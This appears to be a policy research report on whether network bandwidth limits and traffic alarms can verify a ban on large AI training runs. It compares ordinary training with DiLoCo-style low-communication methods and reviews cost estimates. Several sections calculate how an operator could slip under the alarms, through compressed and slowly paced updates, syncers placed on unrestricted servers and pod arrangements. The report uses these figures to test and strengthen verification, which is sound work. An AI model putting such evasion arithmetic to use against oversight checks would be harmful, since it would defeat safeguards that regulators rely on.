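| DiLoCo training of Llama 3.1 8B | Updates exchanged every 500 steps | None, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

The training runs fine-tuned existing models. That should make little difference to the traffic, because the runs still updated all the parameters, as pretraining does.

The method of dividing the work matters more. In the ordinary training runs, each GPU stored only part of the model, so the servers had to send each other parameters as well as gradients at every step. An operator facing a bandwidth limit would keep a complete copy of the model in each server to avoid sending parameters between servers. The ordinary runs therefore show how much traffic training produces when nobody is trying to reduce it.

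### How large the gap was

One comparison put training at about 1 GB/s and text inference at 10 KB/s, a ratio of 100,000. The other training runs used 2 to 3 GB/s, which raises the ratio to between 200,000 and 300,000. These ratios match or exceed the 100,000-fold gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated for DeepSeek-R1, but they are weak confirmation because the servers were doing very little inference. In the text test for which they give a request rate, a request arrived every two seconds and the answer was about 500 words long. That is about 170 tokens per second for each GPU, whereas their calculation assumes up to 10,000 on newer hardware. A busy pod would send far more data, which would shrink the measured gap.

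Image generation came closest to the 1 MB/s threshold. Training produced about 3,000 times as much traffic, but the image server had little margin. If its traffic rose in proportion to its output, generating three images every four seconds would have put it over the threshold.

### Two alarms

The monitor read the traffic rate every 15 seconds, and the first alarm went off if a reading exceeded 1 MB/s. The second went off if traffic reached 2 GB in an hour, to catch transfers made between readings. The link could carry more than 180 GB between two readings, enough for the whole training state of an 8-billion-parameter model.

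The second alarm is stricter over long periods, because 2 GB in an hour averages only 560 KB/s. An image server that sustained 700 KB/s would send 2.5 GB in an hour and trigger the alarm while doing permitted work.

Loading a model sets off both. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 70 times the hourly allowance. One remedy Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest is to exempt infrequent bursts, but DiLoCo traffic also consists of infrequent bursts, so it would be exempt too. The monitor already counted sent and received data separately, so a verifier could instead exempt only large transfers into a pod.

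### How the alarm caught DiLoCo

In the DiLoCo run, each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and exchanged updates with the other server every 500 steps. The model's training state takes about 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so a complete copy fit in each server.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The servers sent each other data only during exchanges, when the recorded rate reached 150 to 200 MB/s, at least 150 times the first alarm's threshold. If those rates are five-minute averages, like others in the experiment, each exchange moved 45 to 60 GB and the run contained only about two exchanges.

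The alarm detected a version of DiLoCo that sent full-size updates all at once, and the operator had made no effort to stay below the threshold. This result is narrower than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's conclusion that the mechanism "withstands basic subversion attempts", including DiLoCo.

A more careful operator would compress the updates and send them slowly while the GPUs worked on the next 500 steps. One update for this model is 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If each step took one second, a server could send about 280 MB during 500 steps without exceeding 2 GB in an hour, so the operator would have to compress the update about sixtyfold. If each step took five seconds, twelvefold compression would be enough. Neither alarm would go off in either case, because traffic would stay below 560 KB/s.

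The experiment did not test whether the model would still learn well from compressed updates that arrive late. It also did not compare the quality of the DiLoCo model with that of the ordinary one. A verifier needs that comparison because an operator gains little from evading an alarm if the resulting model is poor.

### An alarm and a hard limit

An alarm goes off only after traffic has crossed the boundary, and somebody then has to investigate and persuade the operator to stop. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow for live dashboards, periodic reports or both. Periodic reports would come too late at a large site, because 100,000 H100s with their full network could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

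A hard limit slows the traffic without anyone having to respond. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a limit of 1 MB/s would stop a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no run with such a limit in place. A rough calculation from their totals shows that the claim is sound for ordinary training. The 10 TB sent in the ordinary run would take about 80 minutes at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s.

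The limit has a much weaker effect on DiLoCo. Transferring the 100 GB from that run at 1 MB/s would take 28 hours, about 20 times as long as the ordinary run's traffic took without a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give 100 times as an example of a prohibitive slowdown. If the operator also compressed the updates a hundredfold, the transfer would take 17 minutes, and the GPUs could keep computing for most of that time.

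Alarms are still useful alongside a hard limit. The limit has to be high enough for the busiest permitted work, but few pods will be that busy all day. An alarm set below the limit could draw attention to a pod that sends steady traffic at night or more data than its declared work should need. False alarms would be less disruptive than a hard limit set at the same rate, because the pod could keep working while the two sides sorted them out.

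### Who controls the measurements

The monitor ran on the prover's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an average developer could easily hide violations. The monitor also covered only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connections, so it would have missed traffic on a second network card or a management network. In their protocol, the prover vouches for the readings, either by simply asserting that they are accurate or by providing cryptographic evidence from a security chip or a protected part of the processor. Cryptographic evidence is stronger, but a rival government would have to trust the hardware that produced it.

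A related method, which monitors GPUs to detect training, performed much worse when testers tried to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements built into NVIDIA GPUs to distinguish training from inference and other work. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. They also tested it on disguised training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that they tried 20 disguise strategies, one of which cut the detection rate to 42.6%. In that attack, the operator knew how the classifier worked and mixed inference with small updates to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), an add-on that is trained in place of the full model. This slowed the training.

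Those GPU measurements have the same weakness as the network monitor, because the operator controls the software that reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* therefore tested a verifier-owned current probe on a GPU's power supply, while the operator kept full control of the GPU. The tests covered 17 AI models and 25 non-AI programs, and produced 930 recordings of genuine workloads and 680 of workloads designed to deceive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one evasion method, and their thresholds worked in the same experiments whose graphs they had used to choose them.

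The equivalent of the probe for a bandwidth limit is a counter on the cable outside the server. Cankaya estimates that secure taps on a data centre's external links would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Taps on the much faster internal links would probably have to be phased in. A trial needs only a few of these taps, so it could measure traffic independently well before a whole site could.

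### What a convincing trial would include

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that tests on four GPUs can show only a little. Production systems often split one model across dozens of GPUs in several ways at once, whereas the tested models fitted on one or two. The tests left out common ways of making inference more efficient, non-AI programs, and the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning and LoRA may need too little traffic between servers for a limit to obstruct them.

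The researchers' first priority for further work is to repeat the tests on better hardware, followed by attempts to defeat the limit. The reverse order would be more informative. They expect similar results on better hardware, and the gap between ordinary training and inference is already large enough that some error would not erase it. It is much less certain whether a hard limit would withstand a determined attacker, and this could be tested on the same four GPUs.

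A fuller trial would cover at least the following:

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training and DiLoCo under a hard limit, at several rates | Extra time needed to reach the same model quality |
| Compressed updates sent evenly, by a team that knows the rules | The same, and whether any alarm goes off |
| A model too large to train in one pod | Traffic from intermediate results, and the resulting delay |
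| Reinforcement learning and LoRA | How much a model improves within the limit |
| Inference on fully loaded pods, including images and long conversations | Lost output, slower answers and false alarms |
| Weather simulations and researchers' experiments | Which ones need an exemption |
| False readings, extra cables and unused management ports | How many the verifier finds, and how quickly |

The rates should span the existing proposals, from the 100 KB/s in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* to the 125 MB/s that Lucid Computing recommends. The slowest ordinary runs could take months to finish, but testers could measure the delay after a few steps. The DiLoCo runs would need longer, because a loss of quality may appear only after many exchanges.

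Testers could use a small cluster to study delays like those of a large training run, at a small fraction of the price, by lowering the bandwidth limit along with the size of the model. A 16 GB update for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4.4 hours to cross the boundary at 1 MB/s, while a 1.34 TB update for DeepSeek-R1 takes three hours at 125 MB/s.

The test on two servers could not reproduce the effect of having many pods. A training method that works with two groups of GPUs may work badly with several hundred, which would help the verifier. Inference on a large site may also produce traffic that doesn't appear on two servers, which would support the operator's case for a higher limit. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) used records of programs' communication to study how network speed affects training and inference on up to 4,096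 GPUs. They found ranges in which a slower network hardly mattered and points at which performance fell sharply, and both differed widely between workloads. They wanted to know when faster networks are worth buying. Negotiators need similar measurements of performance against network speed, but at much lower speeds, because a single threshold from one cluster would not show how close each workload is to a sharp drop.

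Lucid Computing plans an adversarial trial on a partner's cluster. The trial has to test random routing as well as a bandwidth limit, because the company's design relies on both. Lucid Computing considers the most important weakness to be that an operator could choose which pods sit behind each router. If the operator put pods holding the same part of a model behind one router, a request would reach a suitable pod wherever the router sent it.

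To fix this, the company proposes that auditors periodically reshuffle the pods. It estimates that the operator would then need 30 to 70 hours per pod to move the training state back into a useful arrangement through the limited links. In a trial, the attacking team should be free to choose the first arrangement and know when each reshuffle is due, so that it can look for a way to avoid moving all that data.

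## Training methods that need less bandwidth

An operator trying to train a large model behind a bandwidth limit would use low-communication training instead of averaging gradients between pods at every step. In these methods, groups of chips work separately for many steps and exchange little data. Researchers developed them to combine distant data centres or to pool different owners' hardware over the internet, but an operator could also use them to get round a limit by treating each pod as a group.

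### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the best known of these methods. Google DeepMind's Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided training into rounds of H steps:

1. Every group starts the round with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps and sends nothing to the others.
3. Each group works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round. These changes are its update.
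4. The groups average their updates, either directly or through a central server.
5. Every group applies the average to the parameters it had at the start of the round, so the next round begins with identical copies again.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and reaches 1.04 in one group and 1.10 in another, the average change is 0.07. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested how much this matters. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

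An update contains as many numbers as a gradient, so DiLoCo reduces communication only by sending one every H steps instead of at every step. In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model did slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same amount of computation. Longer rounds made the model somewhat worse. Perplexity (another measure of prediction error) was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

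### Spreading out and shrinking the exchange

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak, because all the groups finish a round together, send everything at once and wait. This is why the alarms in the two-server test caught it. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the burst by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanging them at different times. With two fragments and rounds of 100 steps, one fragment is sent at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250. Dividing a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments reduces the peak by a factor of eight.

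Groups using Streaming DiLoCo also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each group blends it with its current parameters. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommend no more than five. They also rounded each number in the update to 4 bits and found no loss of quality.

The researchers tested the combination by training a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss as ordinary training, 2.45, while sending 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. They estimate that over a 1 Gbps link, the limit Lucid Computing proposes, ordinary training would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, either would take 6.75 hours. The limit would therefore make ordinary training of this small model about 160 times slower, but add only about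 30% to the training time with Streaming DiLoCo.

The parts of the method depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the overlap but without the staggered fragments. The loss spiked whenever late updates arrived, and training broke down after 500 to 900 steps.

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed, compresses updates much further. Each group divides its parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits, along with their positions. It keeps a record of everything it left out and adds most of that to its next update, so a small change that persists from round to round eventually grows large enough to send. This record, called error feedback, also has much of the effect of DiLoCo's momentum.

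Simple rounding reaches its limit much earlier. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that in tests at Google, rounding updates to 4 bits raised a model's loss by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

### Carrying on when a group drops out

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every group has to wait for the slowest, so under a bandwidth limit, one broken limiter could stall the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this with a central program called a syncer. The syncer collects each fragment of the model from whichever groups are ready, waiting briefly for the others. It combines their versions, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back. Groups can use different generations of chips and can join or leave during the run.

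The Team simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88% of chip time went into useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips when machines broke. The two methods produced models that scored about the same on most tests. The Team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the groups in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same long-distance connections was more than ten times slower. The Team reported only the speed of this run, and it describes the comparison as "somewhat contrived" because it had not arranged extra bandwidth between the sites.

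The syncer runs on ordinary processors, without accelerators. If an agreement restricts only pods of accelerators, the operator could run the syncer on unrestricted servers in the same building. Each pod would then only need to send its own update and receive the combined result.

Recovering from a failure would be harder. A group that has lost its state must copy three numbers per parameter from another group. For a model with 10^12 parameters, at 2 bytes per number, that is 6 TB, which would take 13 hours to transfer at 125 MB/s and 69 days at 1 MB/s. The Team's design requires a recovery to finish within one round, so the operator would have to relax that rule or keep recent copies of the state on local storage.

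### The average rate between pods

The average traffic that a group sends, and the same amount that it receives, is

P × b ÷ (c × H × t)

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter before compression, c the compression factor, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the seconds per step.

Take a model with 10^12 parameters, 1 byte for each, an exchange every 100 steps and 10 seconds per step. Without compression, each pod has to send

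10^12 × 1 ÷ (1 × 100 × 10) = 10^9 bytes per second, or 1 GB/s.

With hundredfold compression, the rate falls to 10 MB/s. That would be well within Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB/s, but ten times the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

The formula assumes that traffic flows evenly, which requires sending fragments of the model at staggered times. Decoupled DiLoCo comes close to an even flow because it divides the model into 24 fragments of similar size and sends one at every step. The formula also assumes that each pod sends one update and receives one. If the pods average their updates in a ring, without a central server, each sends and receives up to twice as much.

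The time per step depends on the other quantities. At six operations per parameter for each token, a pod that performs s operations per second and processes n tokens per step takes t = 6 × P × n ÷ s. Putting this into the formula gives

b × s ÷ (6 × n × c × H).

The bandwidth needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. A larger model has larger updates, but each step takes proportionally longer, so there is more time to send them. A rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators performs about 7.2 × 10^16 operations per second at the efficiency Meta achieved. If it processes a million tokens per step, synchronizes every 100 steps (H = 100) and sends 1 byte per parameter, it needs 120 MB/s whether the model has 100 billion parameters or a trillion. A larger model therefore doesn't in itself make a limit harder to evade, as long as one copy fits in the pod.

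Each pod needs more bandwidth when an operator uses more pods. The operator has to divide each batch among them, so each pod has fewer tokens to process and its steps are shorter. Developers can offset this by processing more tokens per step than the 16 million Meta used for Llama 3, but beyond some point a larger batch teaches the model little more. The 10-second step in the example is about right for 130 racks sharing 16 million tokens.

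Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth than dense models because the time per step depends on the parameters active for each token, while the update covers all of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the rack in the example would need about 18 times as much bandwidth to train it, or 2.2 GB/s before compression. Many large models now use this design, so experiments on dense models probably make evasion look easier than it would be.

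### What the published savings are measured from

Researchers report savings of 146, 400 or 500 times, but these figures are not directly comparable. Some include the longer interval between exchanges, which the formula counts separately as H, and they start from number formats of different sizes. The table converts them to the compression factor c for b = 1, meaning 8 bits per parameter.

| Method | Published saving | What it includes | H | c when b = 1 |
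|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 500 times | Only the longer interval | 500 | None |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 400 times | 100 from the interval, 4 from sending 4 bits | 100 | 2 |
| Covenant-72B (SparseLoCo) | 146 times | Only compression, from 32 bits | 30 | 37 |
| SparseLoCo, 512 million parameters, mild setting | Update of 17.2 MB | Only compression | 15 | 30 |
| The same, strongest setting | Update of 5.45 MB | Only compression | 15 | 94 |

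Contributors trained the model Covenant-72B over the internet with SparseLoCo, in return for rewards from a blockchain-based scheme. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each group sent 64 of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times smaller than a 32-bit update, but only 37 times smaller than an 8-bit one and 18 times smaller than the 4-bit updates that Streaming DiLoCo already uses without losing quality.

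The hundredfold compression in the example is therefore more than the Covenant team used. The nearest published result is for the strongest SparseLoCo setting in the table, where a model with 512 million parameters reached a loss of 2.79, compared with 2.70 for the mild setting and 2.69 for ordinary training. The update sizes for these settings may be slightly too low, because they are close to the theoretical minimum for recording the positions. Lidin and colleagues found that coding the positions so tightly took too much extra work, and their simpler method would reduce the factor of 94 to about 73.

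With Covenant's settings, H = 30 and c = 37, training a model with 10^12 parameters and 10-second steps would require each pod to send about 90 MB/s. A 125 MB/s outbound limit would allow this, but a 20 MB/s limit would block it. The method has worked on a model with 72 billion parameters. To get under 1 MB/s, c × H would have to reach 100,000, about 90 times the value in the Covenant run.

Incoming traffic is a bigger obstacle. Each Covenant group downloaded the updates of all the others and averaged them itself. With 20 groups, a pod in the example would have to receive about 1.7 GB/s. A central server could do the averaging and send back only the result, but the result would be larger than a single update because the groups select different parameters to send. If 20 groups each chose 1.6% of the parameters independently, the average would contain changes to 27% of them. The server would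 have to compress the result again, and the Covenant run provides no evidence of how much that would reduce the model's quality.

### Splitting one model over slow links

In the DiLoCo family, every group normally holds a complete copy of the model. The training state of a model with 10^12 parameters takes up 8 to 16 TB, which might just fit in a Blackwell rack with 13.5 TB of fast memory but is far too large for a pod of 16 H100s with 1.28 TB. DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary data parallelism, according to Douillard and colleagues, although the server's ordinary memory can hold most of the extra data until the chips need it.

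If the model doesn't fit in one pod, the operator has to divide its layers among several pods, as in pipeline parallelism. SWARM, a method that Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, does this over unreliable connections. If the machine holding the next group of layers is slow or has failed, another machine with the same layers takes over.

Splitting a model this way becomes easier as its layers get wider. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the calculations for each token but only doubles the number of values that pass to the next layer. The chips therefore spend longer computing for each byte they send. Researchers call this the square-cube law of distributed training.

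The traffic between pods is still heavy. Llama 3's largest model would need a chain of six pods, each with 16 H100s, to hold its training state. At the speed per GPU that Meta achieved, the chain could process about 15,800 tokens per second. For each token, a pod in the middle would receive 33 KB of intermediate results from one neighbour and 33 KB of corrections from the other, and send the same amount. It would therefore receive about 1 GB/s and send about 1 GB/s.

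To keep up this speed under a 125 MB/s limit, the operator would have to compress these intermediate results, or activations, about eightfold, from 16 bits per value to 2. A 1 MB/s limit would require thousandfold compression. Unlike an update, an activation belongs to one particular piece of text, so a pod can't make up in the next round for what it left out. Errors can also build up as the data passes through more pods. A limit near 1 MB/s therefore looks much more effective against models that are too large for one pod.

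An operator could combine the two approaches by making each chain of pods one DiLoCo group. The links would then carry both activations and updates. Activations have to move during every training step, so exchanging updates less often would not reduce that part of the traffic.

### The largest runs so far

Developers have trained several models over the internet. The table compares the largest of these, and two tests at Google, with ordinary runs. The computation figures for the low-communication runs are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

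| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scaling tests, largest model | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | DiLoCo, up to 4 groups |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality test with the most computation | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 groups |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | DiLoCo, up to 14 groups |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Compressed exchange at every step |
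| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | SparseLoCo, up to 20 groups |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Ordinary |
| Llama 3, largest model | 405 billion | About 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Ordinary |

INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 112 H100s in groups of eight. Lidin and colleagues report that the groups trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82% of the time. For Covenant-72B, groups of at least eight B200s (a type of Blackwell accelerator) trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates in 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. On average, about 17 groups contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point.

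That 94.5% is a poor guide to how the run would perform under a bandwidth limit. Lidin and colleagues report it for connections of at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, sending one compressed update of about 2 GB would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take about ten. Either the links were faster than stated or some of the transfer took place outside the 70 seconds. The figure also measures only the share of the schedule set aside for computing. Judging by the batch sizes in the report, each B200 performed about 530 trillion operations per second, roughly half what it would have performed at Meta's efficiency.

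Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster, scored 65.5%. Both scored higher than Covenant-72B on some tests of common sense. These comparisons don't show how much the training method affected the scores, because the three developers used different data and Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Completing a large run over slow links doesn't guarantee a useful model. Of two other models trained this way, INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7% on MMLU and Psyche Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

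### What slow links cost in quality

Controlled comparisons exist only for smaller models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary training and with DiLoCo, adjusting the settings for each. They then used the trends in those results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss was with an exchange every 30 steps.

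| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 550 million | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | 0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo gains on ordinary training as models grow, and with two groups it eventually overtakes it. Charles and colleagues expect the improvement to continue. But with four groups, DiLoCo still trailed ordinary training by about 0.3% between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. The gap may have stopped shrinking, or the settings for the largest models, which the researchers predicted instead of tuning, may have been slightly off.

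Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues found that in ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters and the number of tokens grows with N. By that trend, the 1.1% higher loss from training a model of 2.4 billion parameters with eight groups is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the computation, and the 3.7% penalty for SparseLoCo's strongest setting to wasting about half.

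Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula for DiLoCo that includes the number of groups, M:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116.

For a model with 10^12 parameters, the formula predicts that DiLoCo would match ordinary training with about 13 groups. With 780 groups, one for each 128-chip pod at a site with 100,000 H100s, the loss would be about 5% higher. These predictions are very rough, because the researchers fitted the formula to at most eight groups and to models hundreds of times smaller. Even at 10 billion parameters, their trend for ordinary training predicts a loss of 2.02, but the actual loss was 2.09, an error much larger than the difference between the two methods.

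Other results are mixed. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that its method and ordinary training produced nearly equal average scores for models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method also matched ordinary training on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. But the Team notes that Acker and colleagues had worse results with their version of DiLoCo in 2025. The Team concludes that later training does not repair a model that comes out of pretraining weaker.

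### How far this is from a frontier run

In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. It used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier, and about half of the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Low-communication training is already close to the scale that such a treaty would prohibit, but it is still small compared with the training of the most advanced models. Llama 3 took 80 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Developers now usually train their best models on more than 100,000 accelerators, while the Covenant run combined updates from at most 20 groups at a time.

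The lack of a larger run is only weak evidence that one would fail. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford fast links, so they have had little reason to accept even a small loss of quality. A government under a bandwidth limit would have a much stronger reason to try. Charles and colleagues simulated the communication for larger models and estimate that training a model the size of the largest Llama 3 could keep the chips busy half the time over links of 0.7 Gbps (88 MB/s), with 300 steps between exchanges and no further compression. They did not train a model of that size, so the simulation doesn't show how good it would be.

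Several problems could still appear at that scale. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of DiLoCo and ordinary training above 10 billion parameters, or a test on a mixture-of-experts model as large as DeepSeek-V3. The strongest compression has worked without much loss only on models far smaller than Covenant-72B. Some problems might also appear only after months of full-size training, so a short test would miss them.

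The number of groups may be the hardest part to scale. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much data and computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo with at most 32 groups. These tests used small models, and larger ones may make better use of many groups. An operator confined to pods of 16 H100s would need more than 6,000 pods to use 100,000 chips, about 200 times the number of groups in Sarfi and colleagues' largest test.

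## How far a limit slows a large pretraining run

Two estimates from 2026 differ widely for the same bandwidth. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) simulates training on small groups of chips and estimates that, with 1 Gbps links, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost only about 30% more than in an ordinary cluster. Lucid Computing estimates that pods limited to 1 Gbps would take at least 350 times as long as unrestricted ones to train a model with 60 trillion parameters. Most of the difference comes from model size. A copy of Rahman's model fits in the memory of each group of chips, while Lucid Computing's model would fill at least 16 pods.

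### Training on groups too small to register

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a developer who wants to avoid the registration rule in the institute's draft treaty. The developer keeps each group of chips at or below 16 H100-equivalents and connects the groups over the internet, typically at 100 Mbps. The simulator looks for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of training. It takes the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by several efficiency factors, each between 0 and 1:

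- **Time between exchanges.** Groups drift apart when they train separately for H steps. The factor is 1 − α log10(H), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. An exchange every 50 steps therefore costs about 9%.
- **Compression.** The simulator assumes that groups can compress their updates 150-fold at a cost of 1%, based on the Covenant-72B run.
- **Number of groups.** Averaging the updates of many copies loses part of what each has learned. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually accounts for most of the loss.
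- **Splitting the model.** If one copy has to span several groups, a further factor covers the damage from compressing the intermediate results that pass between them.

At 100 Mbps, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 operations is with 34 groups of 16 GH200s, NVIDIA accelerators that match the H100's speed but have more memory. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in the time allowed. The factors multiply to 0.37, so the run would be equivalent to one of 10^25 operations in an ordinary cluster.

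A second adjustment accounts for the limit on model size. For a fixed amount of computation, training works best with roughly 20 tokens of data per parameter. Each of the 34 groups can hold only 160 billion parameters, so the operator would have to use about seven times too much data. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be as good as one from an ordinary run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations. He considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often choose a smaller model and more data to make inference cheaper.

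The simulator gives the operator 740 days. The limit comes from a formula by the research group Epoch AI:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A developer planning a run longer than T would do better to wait and start a shorter one with better technology. At current growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, which would raise T to about two years.

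Rahman says that six-month runs would also exceed the legal thresholds by wide margins, but many of the hardware combinations he lists only just reach their targets in two years. To reach the same targets in six months, a developer would need at least four times as many chips.

### What each bandwidth costs

The table gives the cheapest hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run at each speed. At the same prices, a single cluster of about 200 H100s could do the work for about $10 million.

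| Bandwidth per group | Groups | Parameters | Steps between exchanges | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps (125 MB/s) | 16 of 16 H100s | 91 billion | 2 | $12.9 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 300 Mbps (37.5 MB/s) | 23 of 16 H100s | 91 billion | 7 | $18.6 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 Mbps (12.5 MB/s) | 34 of 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 19 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
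| 30 Mbps (3.75 MB/s) | 168 of 50 A100s | 250 billion | 61 | $118.6 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 Mbps (1.25 MB/s) | 3,082 of 16 GH200s | 310 billion | 4 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Cutting bandwidth from 1 Gbps to 30 Mbps, a 33-fold reduction, raises the cost about ninefold. A further cut to 10 Mbps multiplies that cost by almost 24. At 10 Mbps, the simulator splits each copy of the model between two groups instead of giving each group a full copy. The number of chips implies that they would spend about 99% of their time waiting for data.

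The jump probably exaggerates the effect of a limit near 1 MB/s, because the operator could keep the arrangement from the 30 Mbps case and exchange updates about every 180 steps instead of every 61. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that the loss rose only gradually, and less for larger models. Rahman also writes that training would remain workable at lower speeds with longer intervals and stronger compression.

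Other assumptions favour the operator. If 34 groups exchanged updates as in the Covenant run, each would have to receive updates from the other 33, unless a central server combined the updates and compressed the result as tightly as the individual updates. The simulator also assumes that the operator has tens of trillions of tokens of good data for the largest runs and that no group finishes late.

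Bandwidth hardly affects whether a run can exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman finds that two groups of 16 H100s, costing $1.6 million, could exceed it within two years. By the same figures, one group alone would reach about 80% of the ceiling in that time, so a stricter limit on the link between groups would achieve little. The treaty would need smaller groups or a way to detect runs that last for years.

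Much larger runs are expensive and wasteful. Matching the computation of the largest Llama 3 model would take 625 groups and $441 million, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 groups and $3.8 billion. After the quality adjustment, the 10^26 FLOP run is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate Rahman cites for GPT-4, a 2023 model. His conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" is therefore too strong.

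The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many groups. He intends most of these extrapolations to be pessimistic, and a comparison with a formula fitted by Charles and colleagues supports this. For 34 groups and 160 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss about 1.7% higher than with ordinary training, equivalent to wasting 30% of the computation, while the simulator assumes 63%. But the formula is based on experiments with at most eight groups, so both estimates could be wrong.

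### How random routing obstructs a split model

Lucid Computing's estimate concerns a declared data centre where inspectors have installed limiters. Each pod is a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators with a limit of 1 Gbps in each direction. The secret model has 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model the pods are meant to serve, and uses 4 trillion of them for each token.

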